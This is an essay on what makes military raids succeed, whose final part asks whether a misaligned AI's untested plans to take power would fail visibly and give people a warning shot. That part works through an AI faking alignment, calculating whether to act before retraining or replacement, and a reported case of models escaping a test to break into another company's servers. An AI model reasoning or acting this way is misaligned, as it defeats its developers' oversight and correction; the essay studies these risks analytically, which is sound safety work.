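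Men who have practised the alternatives can also change plans without stopping to discuss it, as Sydnor's men did at Son Tay. *And the Oscar for Best Skill-Improvement Method Goes to…* (Coyle, 2013), a blog post, says the bin Laden raiders used their replicas of the compound to work through what they would do if the house was booby-trapped, the men inside were armed, Pakistani troops arrived or a helicopter went down. The replicas had a fence where the compound had a solid wall, which may well have contributed to the helicopter crash during the raid, although Coyle says they matched the compound down to "every gate, every wall" and concludes that the raiders "ran the mission perfectly". Preparing for the loss of a helicopter helped the SEALs more that night than the accuracy of the replicas did.

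McRaven told the Academy of Achievement that special operators have to rehearse in detail, and that anyone who thinks they can do a complicated operation "in a cavalier manner" has never been in the business. The hurried preparations for Entebbe and the 2026 rescue do not contradict him, because those men had spent years learning to storm buildings or fly helicopters at night. They lacked only the time to practise the particular plan.

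Rehearsal can't check a plan's premise, such as the belief that Son Tay still held prisoners, or test a feature the mock-up lacks, such as the solid walls at Abbottabad. People find these mistakes in other ways, for instance by sending a scout to watch the camp, asking an engineer to compare the mock-up with photographs, or letting a weather forecaster talk to the pilots.

### Twenty steps at 95 per cent

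A simple model can compare the effects of simplicity, practice and recovery. Suppose a raid has *n* steps, all of which must work, and each step works with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole raid works is then *p*^*n*.

If a raid has twenty independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 95 per cent chance, the raid's chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. A planner could have good reason to trust each step and still expect the raid to fail almost two times in three.

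Suppose a step works with probability *p*, and the men can recover from a share *r* of failures, for example by using a spare aircraft or another door. The step then succeeds, with or without recovery, with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. If they recover from four failures in five, a step that works 95 per cent of the time without recovery succeeds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 99 per cent of the time.

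| Reliability of each step | Chance of success with 20 steps | Chance of success with 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, no recovery | 36% | 60% |
| 95%, recovery from four failures in five | 82% | 90% |
| 99%, no recovery | 82% | 90% |
| 99%, recovery from four failures in five | 96% | 98% |

If a plan has twenty steps that each work 95 per cent of the time, halving the number of steps raises the chance of success from 36 to 60 per cent. Practising until each step works 99 per cent of the time raises it to 82 per cent, as does recovering from four failures in five. Simplicity helps most when the steps are unreliable. At 99 per cent a step, going from twenty steps to ten raises the chance of success only from 82 to 90 per cent. A force with no time to practise therefore has the most to gain from a simple plan. The Americans in Iran in 2026 had little time, and their plan required them to assemble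 helicopters on a farm, so they needed a good way to recover from failures.

Practice and recovery have the same effect in the table, but they protect against different problems. Practice improves only the steps that the rehearsal copies faithfully. A spare helicopter helps whatever happened to the first one, as long as the same thing does not happen to the spare. The planners of the Abbottabad raid did not know about the effect of the wall, but they had a spare Chinook to replace the helicopter lost because of it.

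The five raids in which the force carried out the assault and got home also suggest that recovering from failures mattered a great deal. If each raid had consisted of twenty steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, more than four in five such raids would have had no failed step. But all five had at least one serious failure. The comparison is rough, because journalists and historians tend to write about what went wrong. Even so, the record better fits forces whose plans often fail in places but who cope well than forces whose plans rarely fail.

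Recovery during a raid can't correct a false premise, such as a mistaken belief that prisoners are at the target, so the overall chance of success is the chance that the premise is true multiplied by the chance that the raid works. If the prisoners are 50 per cent likely to be there and the raid has an 82 per cent chance of working, the chance of rescuing anyone is 41 per cent. Adding recovery to steps that already work 99 per cent of the time raises this to 48 per cent. With the original raid, evidence that makes the prisoners' presence 80 per cent likely raises the chance of a rescue from 41 to 65 per cent. Once a force is well trained, its commanders may gain more from another week of checking the target than from another week of practice.

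All these numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how reliable the steps of a raid are. The model assumes that failures are independent, but in 1980 dust affected all seven helicopters that were still flying. When failures share a cause, spare aircraft help less than the table suggests. The model also leaves out the time that recovery takes, and the hijackers at Entebbe could have used that time.

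Even the number of steps is partly the planner's choice. Splitting one step into two, each with the same 95 per cent chance of success, lowers the estimated odds without changing the raid. The model is useful for comparing changes to one plan, but not for estimating the odds of a real raid.

### The practice behind McRaven's eight raids

Repetition is one of McRaven's six principles, but the eight raids he studied differed widely in how much they were rehearsed. The Germans who took Eben Emael rehearsed extensively. According to The Objective Standard, they trained on the forts in Czechoslovakia, then came back and practised every detail again. The Son Tay raiders also rehearsed extensively, while the Saint-Nazaire force had one dress rehearsal and the Entebbe force had about a day of practice. It is harder to say how much the frogmen at Alexandria and the midget-submarine crews who attacked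 the *Tirpitz* rehearsed, because learning to handle their craft was a large part of preparing for the mission.

The rescue of Mussolini from the Gran Sasso seems to have had almost no rehearsal. After Italy's surrender became public on 8 September 1943, the German paratroopers near Rome had to disarm Italian units. *Otto Skorzeny and the Real Conduct of Unternehmen Eiche and Unternehmen Panzerfaust* (Handschuh, 2017), a thesis by a German officer, says that General Kurt Student and his men began planning the rescue on 11 September, once they controlled Rome. They flew the next day. *Operation Eiche* (2015), a chronology in the US Army history journal *Veritas*, dates the planning to 10 and 11 September. Neither source mentions a rehearsal, and the men would hardly have had time for one.

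The plan began to go wrong in the air. The leading gliders circled to gain height while those behind flew straight on, so Skorzeny's glider ended up in front. The Germans then lost radio contact with Rome, which ruled out the plan to fly Mussolini from an airfield at L'Aquila. As a last resort, Student's personal pilot landed a light aircraft beside the hotel and took off again with Mussolini and Skorzeny. The Germans had brought an Italian general with them in the hope that the Italian guards would not fire, and none did.

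Handschuh also doubts the usual story of who planned and led the raid. In his account, Skorzeny's job was to find Mussolini, Major Harald Mors planned the raid, and Lieutenant Georg von Berlepsch led the assault company. Skorzeny asked to come along and brought 17 men. Handschuh lists McRaven among the many writers who used Skorzeny's memoirs. The Veritas chronology also relies on Skorzeny, through an account he gave the Americans in 1947, but it roughly agrees with Handschuh on the dates. If Handschuh is right, one of the eight cases behind the theory is based partly on the memoirs of a man who exaggerated his own role.

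The planners of the Cabanatuan raid had a little more time. Krivdo, a historian of US Army special operations, puts the start of planning at 6:30 am on 27 January 1945 and the assault at 7:45 pm on 30 January. The Rangers spent much of that time walking more than twenty miles through Japanese-held country. Krivdo's detailed timeline includes no rehearsal.

The Americans spent the time on reconnaissance instead. Two teams of Alamo Scouts, the army's reconnaissance specialists, went ahead and joined Filipino guerrillas who lived within ten miles of the camp. When the scouts found a Japanese division marching past it, the Rangers delayed the attack by 24 hours. Two scouts dressed as farmers then spent a day in a hut 300 metres from the main gate, questioning local people and drawing maps. They learned how many guards there were, when the guards changed and which way the gate opened.

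The ground in front of the camp was almost bare. A guerrilla leader had noticed that the guards always stared at passing American aircraft, so the planners arranged for a night fighter to fly over with its engine cutting out and backfiring while the Rangers crawled forward. The guerrillas blocked the road on both sides using 50 landmines. Half an hour after the first shot, the last prisoners were out of the camp.

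The plan's worst error was underestimating how many prisoners would be too weak to walk. The Rangers had to keep borrowing ox carts from villages along the way and ended up with 71, about three times as many as their commander had expected to need. They freed 516 prisoners. Two Rangers and 26 guerrillas were killed, and two of the freed men died of heart attacks during or just after the escape.

Joseph Cataldo, the Son Tay raid's chief medical officer, learned from that error. Before the raid, he studied the condition of prisoners in earlier rescues and arranged for the raiders to carry special food, warm ponchos and loose shoes in several sizes. According to Krivdo, questioning of prisoners released in 1972 confirmed Cataldo's predictions. The Son Tay force had never tried to free anyone from that camp, but it could draw on another force's first attempt a quarter of a century earlier. A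 full-dress rehearsal could not have shown Cataldo what the prisoners would need, because the men playing them would have been healthy.

Gran Sasso and Cabanatuan show that even among the cases McRaven chose, a raid can succeed without a full rehearsal. He could answer that both forces were already highly skilled. The Rangers had carried out several successful raids, and the scouts had freed small groups of prisoners in New Guinea. That is fair, but it means general skill can replace much of the repetition, at least when the force knows the target well or the guards do not shoot.

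### When practice takes too long

The rescues at Gran Sasso, Cabanatuan and Entebbe all had short preparations and freed the people they set out to free. The Son Tay raid, which had the longest preparation of the four, freed nobody. *Handfuls of Heroes on Desperate Ventures* (Gray, 1999), a strategist's survey of why special operations succeed, blames Son Tay's failure on "undue planning time", which let the intelligence go stale.

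Suppose a prisoner has a 5 per cent chance of being moved each week. After ten weeks, there is a 60 per cent chance that he is still there. If ten weeks of practice raise the raiders' chance of freeing him, if he is still there, from 60 to 90 per cent, their overall chance is 54 per cent, lower than the 60 per cent they would have had by going at once. If the weekly chance of a move is only 1 per cent, the same practice raises their overall chance to 81 per cent and is well worth the wait.

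Whether a commander should practise for longer therefore depends on how often the target moves. The Italians moved Mussolini from one island to another, then to an air base and the mountain hotel within about five weeks, so a ten-week training programme would have been useless. Bin Laden had stayed in one house for years, so the Americans could practise for three weeks with little risk that he would move.

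Gray's criticism of Son Tay needs a correction, though. The prisoners left in July, before the task group existed, so shorter training in the autumn would only have brought the raiders to an empty prison a few weeks earlier. To find any prisoners, they would have had to go within about two months of analysts first noticing the signals in the yard.

### Explanations that put less weight on rehearsal

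Gray groups the conditions that help special operations under eleven headings, including politics, strategy, technology and the enemy's weaknesses, but he does not believe anyone can write a formula for success. The conditions depend on one another, and a force can sometimes make up for a lack of one with more of another. Gray lists nine qualities under tactical competence, including good intelligence, secrecy, highly trained people and "simple, fault-tolerant plans", but not rehearsal of the particular mission. He says good intelligence is close to absolutely necessary.

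Gray's phrase "fault-tolerant" adds the idea of redundancy, which is not among McRaven's six principles, although McRaven brought spare helicopters for the Abbottabad raid. A complicated plan with many spare parts can survive more failures than a simple plan with none. Gray cites the 1980 mission as a plan that was not fault-tolerant enough.

Gray also measures success differently, by whether a raid helped to win a war or serve a policy. Even a tactical failure can do that if it raises morale or impresses the enemy. This measure is sensible for a government, but it makes his account hard to test. Some of his eleven headings can also replace others, so almost any result will fit.

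*Beyond Surprise* (Johnson, 1995) is a thesis by a Navy lieutenant at the school where McRaven had written his. It argues that a small force can win if it makes decisions faster and more accurately than the enemy and carries them out sooner. Johnson calls this a cybernetic advantage, after the science of control through feedback. In his view, the difference between the two sides' reaction times matters much more than the length of the operation.

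Johnson tests the idea on four operations: a raid by American rangers on the village of St. Francis in 1759, naval captain Thomas Cochrane's attacks along the French coast in 1808, an attempt to free prisoners of war near Hammelburg in Germany in 1945, and a SEAL raid on Paitilla airport in Panama in 1989. None of the operations he counts as successful achieved much surprise. The force sent to Hammelburg surprised the enemy and still failed. At Paitilla, relative superiority shifted between the two sides twice within a few minutes, a counterexample to McRaven's view that a small force seldom regains it.

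Johnson's idea fits several of the seven raids better than a theory of surprise does. At Entebbe the commandos lost much of their surprise when they encountered the sentry, but the hijackers were still working out what was happening when Ofer came through the door. At Abbottabad the SEALs took fifteen minutes to reach bin Laden after a noisy crash, and nobody in the house organised a defence during that time. In 1980 the failure was on the American side. The crew of the leading transport knew that clear air lay ahead, but a helicopter pilot turned back without that information.

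Johnson's planning model still includes rehearsal, in a phase when the force refines its plan, considers what might go wrong and practises repeatedly. He also lists qualities that help a force decide quickly, such as short lines of communication, cohesion, freedom for the commander on the spot, and men who understand that commander's aim. Full-dress rehearsals can build several of these qualities.

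Johnson's evidence has the same defect as McRaven's, and he uses half as many cases. He describes his four operations as illustrations, and he judged which side decided faster after he knew which side had won. Schroden jokes that papers on special operations theory follow a template, which includes testing the new theory on cases "hand-picked" to make it look superior. He admits to following the template himself, and he applies his own theory to the bin Laden raid.

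### Learning only from success

In his thesis, McRaven examined a selected group of successful missions and drew from them the factors that had led to success. This approach produces selection bias, the error of inferring causes of success from cases chosen because they succeeded.

Imagine 100 raids, 80 with thorough rehearsal and 20 without, and suppose half of each group succeed. A historian who studies only the 50 successes will find that 40 of them, or 80 per cent, had thorough rehearsal. Rehearsal will seem to explain the successes, although in this example it made no difference. The historian could discover this only by studying the 50 failures, 80 per cent of which had thorough rehearsal too.

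The raids at Gran Sasso and Cabanatuan succeeded without a full rehearsal, so a full rehearsal is not necessary for success. But successful raids alone cannot show that rehearsal improves the odds, because that requires comparing them with failed ones.

McRaven left out failures such as the German raid of May 1944 on the headquarters of the Yugoslav partisan leader Josip Broz Tito in Bosnia, which did not eliminate him. Eyre, in *Operation Rösselsprung and the Elimination of Tito, 25 May 1944*, blames mediocre intelligence and inadequate tactical planning. McRaven's theory covers this kind of operation, a direct-action raid against a single, well-defended target. If he had included it beside the Gran Sasso raid of eight months earlier, he could have asked why two German raids had opposite results.

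The seven raids in the table at the start of this section have a similar weakness. Including two failures helps, but all seven are well known because of how they ended. A raid that failed quietly or succeeded without drama had little chance of becoming famous.

Hindsight adds to the problem. Whoever draws McRaven's curve usually knows the result, and may also judge whether the plan was simple and the rehearsal thorough. After Abbottabad, an observer could call the spare helicopters good planning. If the second Black Hawk had collided with one of them, another observer could have called the same plan too complicated. To avoid this, someone would have to score the plans before the forces left and compare the unchanged scores with the results.

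### What better evidence would look like

A larger sample would help. Telling a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 per cent would take roughly 80 rehearsed raids and 80 unrehearsed ones, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. There will never be enough famous raids for this, but there might be enough routine ones. McRaven's forces in Afghanistan were attacking ten or twelve targets a night, a pace that would add up to more than 3,500 a year if sustained. At that rate they can't have built a copy of each house and practised on it for weeks, so most of those raids must have depended on general skill.

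The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Five of the seven raids in the table succeeded if success means carrying out the assault and getting home, but only four did if it means achieving the mission's purpose, which excludes Son Tay. Rescues are harder to classify because hostages may die in them. Four of the Entebbe hostages died, and most people still call the raid a triumph. A researcher could change the published success rate considerably by choosing how many deaths a successful rescue may include.

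Even a large sample of raids could be misleading, because commanders rehearse most for the hardest targets. Raids with more rehearsal might fail more often even if rehearsal helped every one of them. Later raids in a series are also easier than the first. Within a month of Cabanatuan, according to Krivdo, American forces raided three more camps in the Philippines and freed over 9,000 people, but they already knew from Cabanatuan what condition the prisoners might be in.

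An experiment would avoid these problems by choosing at random which teams rehearse. No government would do this with a real raid, but an army could do it in training. It could give two equally skilled groups of teams the same plan, let only one group practise it, and then change a wall or a guard's position to see which group coped better. This would measure what rehearsing a particular plan adds beyond general skill, which researchers can't isolate from the history of famous raids.

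Surgery offers a closer comparison with real stakes. A surgical team can build a model from a patient's scans and practise that patient's operation on it beforehand, and a hospital can randomly choose which patients get a rehearsed team. The surgeons in both groups already know the operation, so such a trial separates the effect of mission-specific rehearsal from that of general skill. It can measure both operating time and mistakes.

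The lesson from surgery would apply to the parts of a raid that resemble it, such as clearing a building whose layout the men know, but would apply poorly to the rest. Surgeons know the patient will be there, but raiders may find that the prisoners have left the camp. A scan may miss something, as the Abbottabad mock-up did, but an enemy may also hide things deliberately. Rehearsing a raid can also alert the enemy, so commanders may have to choose between rehearsal and secrecy, which surgeons do not. A finding that rehearsal made no difference in surgery would be a reason to doubt how much it does for a raid, but if it did help surgeons, commanders would still not know how much it could do against an enemy.

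### The raids that never took place

All of this concerns only raids that went ahead. Political leaders and commanders cancel many plans before launch, and not at random. Schroden argues that leaders turn to a special operation only when it looks less risky than either a conventional operation or doing nothing. The raids that historians can study are therefore ones that decision-makers had already judged good enough to attempt.

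Rehearsal is part of this filter. Obama waited for McRaven's men to practise before he heard whether the raid was possible, and Gur wanted to see a night landing before he would recommend the Entebbe raid. Suppose half of all plans are sound, with an 80 per cent chance of success, and half are flawed, with a 20 per cent chance. If commanders launch every plan, half the raids succeed. If rehearsals expose four in five of the flawed plans and commanders cancel those, the success rate rises to 70 per cent, even though rehearsal has not improved any of the plans.

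This is a real benefit and may be one of the main reasons to rehearse. But it works only if commanders are willing to cancel, and the British were not after the Saint-Nazaire rehearsal. Cancellations also make the record of launched raids a poor guide to how often new plans work, since many of the worst plans are never launched.

Scouting sometimes stops a raid that would have failed. In August 1943 the Germans planned to rescue Mussolini from La Maddalena, an island off Sardinia, with help from their navy. Veritas dates the plan to 18 August, and the Italians flew Mussolini away ten days later. According to Handschuh, Skorzeny went to the island before the raid could start and overheard policemen talking about the move. If he hadn't heard them, the Germans might have stormed an empty prison, as the Americans did at Son Tay. Instead they called the raid off, and two weeks later they landed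 on the Gran Sasso. Because the cancelled raid isn't counted, a list of raids records one attempt to rescue Mussolini and one success.

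## The argument that an AI's unrehearsed plans would fail visibly

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might some day try to take power from people. It would resemble a raiding force in one important way: its opponents would react as soon as they understood what was happening, and might never allow it a second try. Some people find this reassuring. They expect an AI that has never practised the real thing to botch it, and they expect everyone to notice. Their argument has four premises:

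1. A misaligned AI's large plans would be new and complex.
2. New and complex plans rarely work unless someone has practised them against the real thing.
3. An AI could not practise against the real thing without people noticing.
4. When its early attempts failed, people would see the failure.

If all four are true, people will get a warning shot, meaning a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts them to the danger while they can still respond.

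### Testing the premises on the raids

The first premise is plausible for any plan to overpower humanity, since nobody has ever carried one out. But a new plan can still consist mostly of familiar steps. The Americans who rescued the airman from Iran in 2026 apparently never rehearsed their plan, but they had unloaded helicopters and set up rough airstrips many times. Planners can also simplify a plan, as the Son Tay planners did when they chose to abandon a helicopter inside the prison.

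The second premise is too strong if "rarely" means "almost never". The raids at Gran Sasso and Cabanatuan succeeded with no known rehearsal, and the raid at Entebbe succeeded after about a day of practice. Because of selection bias, these cases can't show how often such plans fail. The forces also had years of training, and an AI might have no comparable experience of the hardest parts of its plan.

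Raiders have often practised in secret. The Son Tay force and Delta Force both practised for weeks or months on copies of their targets, and neither enemy is reported to have learned of the raid that way. But those forces were hiding from a foreign enemy, with help from the government that owned the training grounds. An AI would have to hide its practice from the people who own its computers and can record what it does, so the third premise is stronger for an AI than for a raiding force.

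On the fourth point, not every failure is obvious. The failed 1980 operation in Iran was public the next day, but the failed 2019 operation in North Korea stayed out of the news for years. Most of the raids compared earlier succeeded despite a serious fault, and an AI's plan could likewise go wrong in places without failing.

### Thirty years of trial and error

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI that invents a new technology from existing knowledge and uses it to defeat humanity all at once. In *Contra EY*, Sokolsky (2022) replied that inventors have never been able to work that way.

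Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus, but both companies were building on decades of earlier work. The Wright brothers, who had much less to build on, took four years to make a successful aeroplane, and by Sokolsky's count another 23 years passed before anyone mass-produced one. mRNA vaccines like Moderna's took 36 years to get from the laboratory to mass manufacture.

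An AI with a truly new technology would have to experiment, as the Wrights did, and would need people to carry out the experiments and keep its computers running. Even a pencil requires loggers, miners, railways and ships to make, so an AI that got rid of people too early would soon break down. Sokolsky estimated that an AI would need at least thirty years before it could do without people.

The estimate is weak because an invention may have taken longer than it had to. Sokolsky counts 63 years between an early submarine in 1800 and the first to sink a warship, but a commenter on *Contra EY* points out that there was little pressure to develop submarines for much of that time. Another commenter agrees that an AI would need a lot of trial and error but doubts it would be as slow as people. This commenter expects secrecy to slow an AI down, but expects an AI with human cooperation to be much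 faster than human researchers.

The experiments that would teach an AI the most are also likely to be the most visible. McRaven described a similar conflict between security and repetition. But people can see an experiment without knowing its purpose. Howard's men, for example, attacked practice bridges for days before he told them where the real ones were.

Sokolsky's own forecast also weakens the argument. In it, an AI behaves well for decades while people gradually let it run the world's supply chains, and it turns on them only once it is sure of winning. The need for practice slows the AI but never causes a visible failure. The need for trial and error therefore supports the second premise but gives little support to the fourth.

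### Pinball

A different argument for the second premise is that prediction has limits. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) imagines a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. The ball follows simple geometric rules, but nobody can predict its path for long.

Suppose the ball might be on either of two parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, the paths leave it at slightly different angles and spread out. If each disk has radius *R* and the gap between disks is *L*, then by the next disk the paths are at least

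(2*L* / *R*) × *d*

apart. With a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, the uncertainty grows fivefold at every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, then after twelve bounces it has grown by 5^12, or about 244 million times, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one or miss it.

Greater intelligence hardly helps to predict the ball's path. An AI that could measure the ball's position ten times more precisely could predict less than one and a half bounces further ahead, because 5^1.43 is about 10. Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from determining the starting position much more finely than an atom's width. In a later essay, Heninger and Johnson argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever a system is chaotic in this way.

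Chaos limits what an AI could predict, but its plans would not necessarily fail. Heninger notes that good pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that bring it back to them, so that it spends little time among the disks. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that chaos also limits people, who still make plans that work. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* expects a capable AI to choose plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable events. Howard's plan in 1944 likewise did not depend on the order in which his gliders landed.

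An AI could also prepare backup plans. If it had three separate plans for reaching the same goal, each with an even chance of working, at least one would work seven times in eight. But this assumes that the first failure doesn't make the others harder. At Son Tay, Plan Green worked because the raiders switched to it within moments, before the North Vietnamese could respond. An AI whose first plan failed in public would have to try its second against people who were now looking for it.

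### What practice is for

Ruthenis disputes the second premise in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, arguing that the best action depends only on the goal and on how the environment works. Practice is one way to find out how the environment works, and often the easiest, but someone who already knows that learns nothing more from practising. A person who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre square is a good opening without playing a game. Engineers could in principle get a rocket right the first time by learning the physics from small experiments, although in most cases that would cost far more than building prototypes.

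A commenter answers Ruthenis with another pinball example, this time a real table with worn bumpers and small irregularities. No player, however intelligent, could detect these flaws from a photograph. A player with good sensors might need only a few games instead of thousands, but would still need some. The commenter concludes that an AI developing new technology could likewise greatly reduce the number of experiments, but never to zero.

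Ruthenis replies that sensors scanning the table would be gathering information without anyone needing to practise, which supports the original point. Ruthenis also thinks existing data may contain far more than people have extracted from it, and gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that learned to predict the shapes of proteins from data scientists already had. Another commenter points out that AI has helped drug companies choose better candidates, but that most of those candidates still fail in testing.

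The two sides agree that knowledge of a particular table has to come from somewhere, but they disagree about how much of what an AI would need is already on record. The raids include examples of facts that could be deduced from existing records and facts that required new observation. At Abbottabad, the planners could have worked out the danger of the solid wall from photographs and the known behaviour of helicopters, without flying at all. At Son Tay, nobody could have deduced from pictures taken in June that the prisoners would leave in July.

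People also practise to become faster and to work together, even when they already know all the facts. Ruthenis accepts that deliberate reasoning is too slow to guide a person's muscles in a brawl. Zussman's men at Entebbe knew how to drive out of a plane, but they practised to do it faster. An AI might need less practice of this sort, but it would still have to know how its opponents would react, which even the opponents might not know. The men in the Mercedes at Entebbe still disagreed forty years later about what the sentry had meant to do.

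### The most overconfident AI would act first

The first three premises are about what one capable AI could do. If there are many misaligned AIs, the first to act will probably be one that has overestimated its chances, regardless of what the most capable one could do.

Suppose 100 misaligned AIs each estimate how many years they need to prepare. Each needs ten, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. Each AI acts once its estimated time has passed. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about five years, so the first attempt will come after only half the preparation it needed. With ten AIs, the first attempt typically comes after about seven years, and with three, after a little more than eight. In practice, the earliest AIs would also be the weakest, and probably the worst at judging their own strength.

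These figures assume that the AIs make independent mistakes. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, would tend to make the same ones. If shared errors account for three-quarters of the variance, the first of the 100 AIs would act after about seven and a half years on average. The shared error could also make all of them too cautious. The risks to the helicopters in 1980 were similarly not independent, because one dust cloud affected all of them.

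A cautious AI might also wait until it was almost certain to win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how smarter misaligned AIs could work out that pretending to share their developers' aims would let them gain power later. In that case, the most dangerous systems would make no early attempts.

Waiting is risky too, though, because developers regularly retrain and replace their models. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding now and would have a 60 per cent chance in a year. If there is a 50 per cent chance that its developers will replace it or change its goals during that year, waiting gives it a 30 per cent chance of success, which is still better than acting now. If that chance is 75 per cent, waiting gives it only a 15 per cent chance of success, so it would do better to act now, even with an 80 per cent chance of failing. Commanders face a similar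 choice when their target may move while they rehearse.

If an AI's successor would want the same things, the AI would lose little by waiting, even if it were replaced. If the successor would want different things, a weak AI might prefer a poor chance of success to no chance, or it might do something else, such as admitting that its goals differ and trying to bargain.

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that a weak AI might cause a visible disaster but denies that a much stronger one would: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." So people who reject the argument can still agree that weaker AIs may fail first and in public. They reject a later step in the argument, that people would draw the right conclusion about stronger AIs from a weak one's clumsy failure.

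### Hard things that worked the first time

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) considers the same problem from the human side. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and many researchers fear that people will have to get it right on the first try with an AI strong enough to overpower them. Carlsmith answers that people do sometimes get complex technical things right the first time, such as the moon landing. They do it by working first in lower-stakes situations that are similar enough to learn from.

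Some of that learning came from a fire in 1967 that killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and that six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. By contrast, it says, AI companies can train a model to misbehave less often but can't explain in the same detail what went wrong inside it.

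In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky (2026) is much less hopeful about practising where the stakes are low. His first example is Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s. The engineers could not visit it, so they had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so NASA could not send a correction and never regained contact.

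His second example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during eleven months without gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a centrifuge or a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. The rehearsals for the Abbottabad raid had the same problem, because the helicopter crews practised beside a fence instead of a wall.

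Yudkowsky also uses the fall of France in 1940 as an example. The French wrongly expected the Ardennes forest to delay a German attack for at least three days, long enough to bring up troops. France could have learned from losing many small fights, but once it lost the war it had no chance to rebuild its defences. Similarly, he argues, experiments on weak AIs cannot settle how a strong one will behave, because only the strong one could win.

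Several commenters on *Irretrievability* accept that there is a first critical try but think the dispute is over how much people can learn beforehand. One argues that this is a question of degree, and that the examples of space probes and forts can't settle it for AI. That seems right, because the examples show that tests can miss a fatal difference but not how often they do.

Carlsmith and Yudkowsky both write about people's plans, but much of what they say also applies to an AI's. An AI can gain low-stakes experience because people give it real work. Years of routine raids prepared the SEALs for what they had to do inside bin Laden's house, and ordinary work might likewise teach an AI many of the skills a harmful plan would need. The AI's version of the billion-dollar problem is that this work would not teach it how people behave once they know an AI has turned against them.

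A failed attempt could also be as final for an AI as the bad update was for Viking 1. If its developers found out, they could shut it down, restrict it or train it to pursue different goals, and it would be unable to correct its mistake.

Yudkowsky thinks good engineers succeed mostly because they refuse projects that nobody yet understands well enough, and that the people building advanced AI lack this restraint. A capable AI, however, could show such restraint by waiting until it found an easy plan, as long as it had time.

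The argument that unrehearsed plans fail also applies to people's plans for controlling an AI stronger than themselves. People have never done this, so their plan would also be new, complex and impossible to practise in full. Anyone who expects people to do better than the AI needs a reason other than the novelty of its plan, such as that people have had more relevant practice, that they can survive more failures, or that controlling an AI is easier than overthrowing its owners.

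### Whether anyone would heed the warning

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Soares called the incident a warning shot. It is some evidence that AI systems can misbehave visibly before they are able to do something far worse. It does not show that all of them would, since people know only about the incidents that someone detected.

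The meaning of such events is also open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them, which nobody had intended. According to the report, it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow more harmful behaviour. In a discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a commenter cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who concluded from the reaction to another misbehaving chatbot in 2023 that failed attempts tend to look amateurish and are therefore easy to dismiss.

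*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists the conditions an event would have to meet to bring about effective action. It would have to happen early enough, suddenly, and in a way that shocks people who had not expected it. They would have to blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and someone would need to have a policy ready. Many disasters would meet only some of these conditions. For example, if someone used AI to create a pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and governments might want more AI to develop treatments. The post concludes that there may be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

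*Will there be warning shots?* makes a similar point about COVID. The pandemic did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, though it might have done so whether or not such research had caused it. The page also notes that a shock can produce a very large response aimed at the wrong target, as when the United States invaded Iraq after the September 11 attacks.

The Son Tay planners also had warnings, but they launched the raid anyway because the evidence was mixed and they had other reasons to go. People who see an AI fail may also go ahead, because the failure could have an innocent explanation and they have competitors to beat.

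*Warning shots* (2026) is more hopeful and counts the Hugging Face break-in among the less harmful events that can draw attention to the problem. It argues that nobody can rely on a larger warning and that governments don't need one, since they took nuclear weapons seriously before seeing a detonation. If that is right, the fourth premise matters less than it seems, because people could act on the danger without waiting for an AI to fail.

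### Where an AI differs from a raiding force

An AI's task is harder than a raid in several ways. A state supplies raiders with aircraft, photographs, training grounds and a way home. McRaven said all eight forces he studied had almost unlimited resources. A misaligned AI would at first have only what it could get from the people it was working against.

Raiders also have a narrow target, such as one man or a hundred hostages, and need their advantage only briefly. The Israelis spent 99 minutes on the ground at Entebbe. An AI that wanted lasting control would have to keep its advantage indefinitely, and McRaven warned against special operations that depend on holding what they have taken. On his graph, the area of vulnerability would keep growing as long as people could fight back.

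Other differences favour the AI. It might run many copies of itself, and they could share what one of them had learned, whereas Goren had to learn the plan for Entebbe from a drawing on a sick bag. The copies might also share blind spots, which would make a thousand of them less useful than a thousand independent teams. An AI could also wait for years without losing its skills, as long as nobody replaced it. Raiders usually have a deadline, because hostages may die, prisoners may be moved, or the moonlight may become unsuitable.

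An AI might also become so strong that it did not need finesse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) repeats an argument that disempowering humanity should be easy for a sufficiently superior AI, and should therefore take few of its resources. The raid on Caracas is the nearest comparison, since the Americans had enough firepower to survive mistakes that would have ruined a weaker force. But they still needed intelligence to know which house Maduro was sleeping in. The argument also does not show that an AI could become that strong without first spending a long period as the weaker side.

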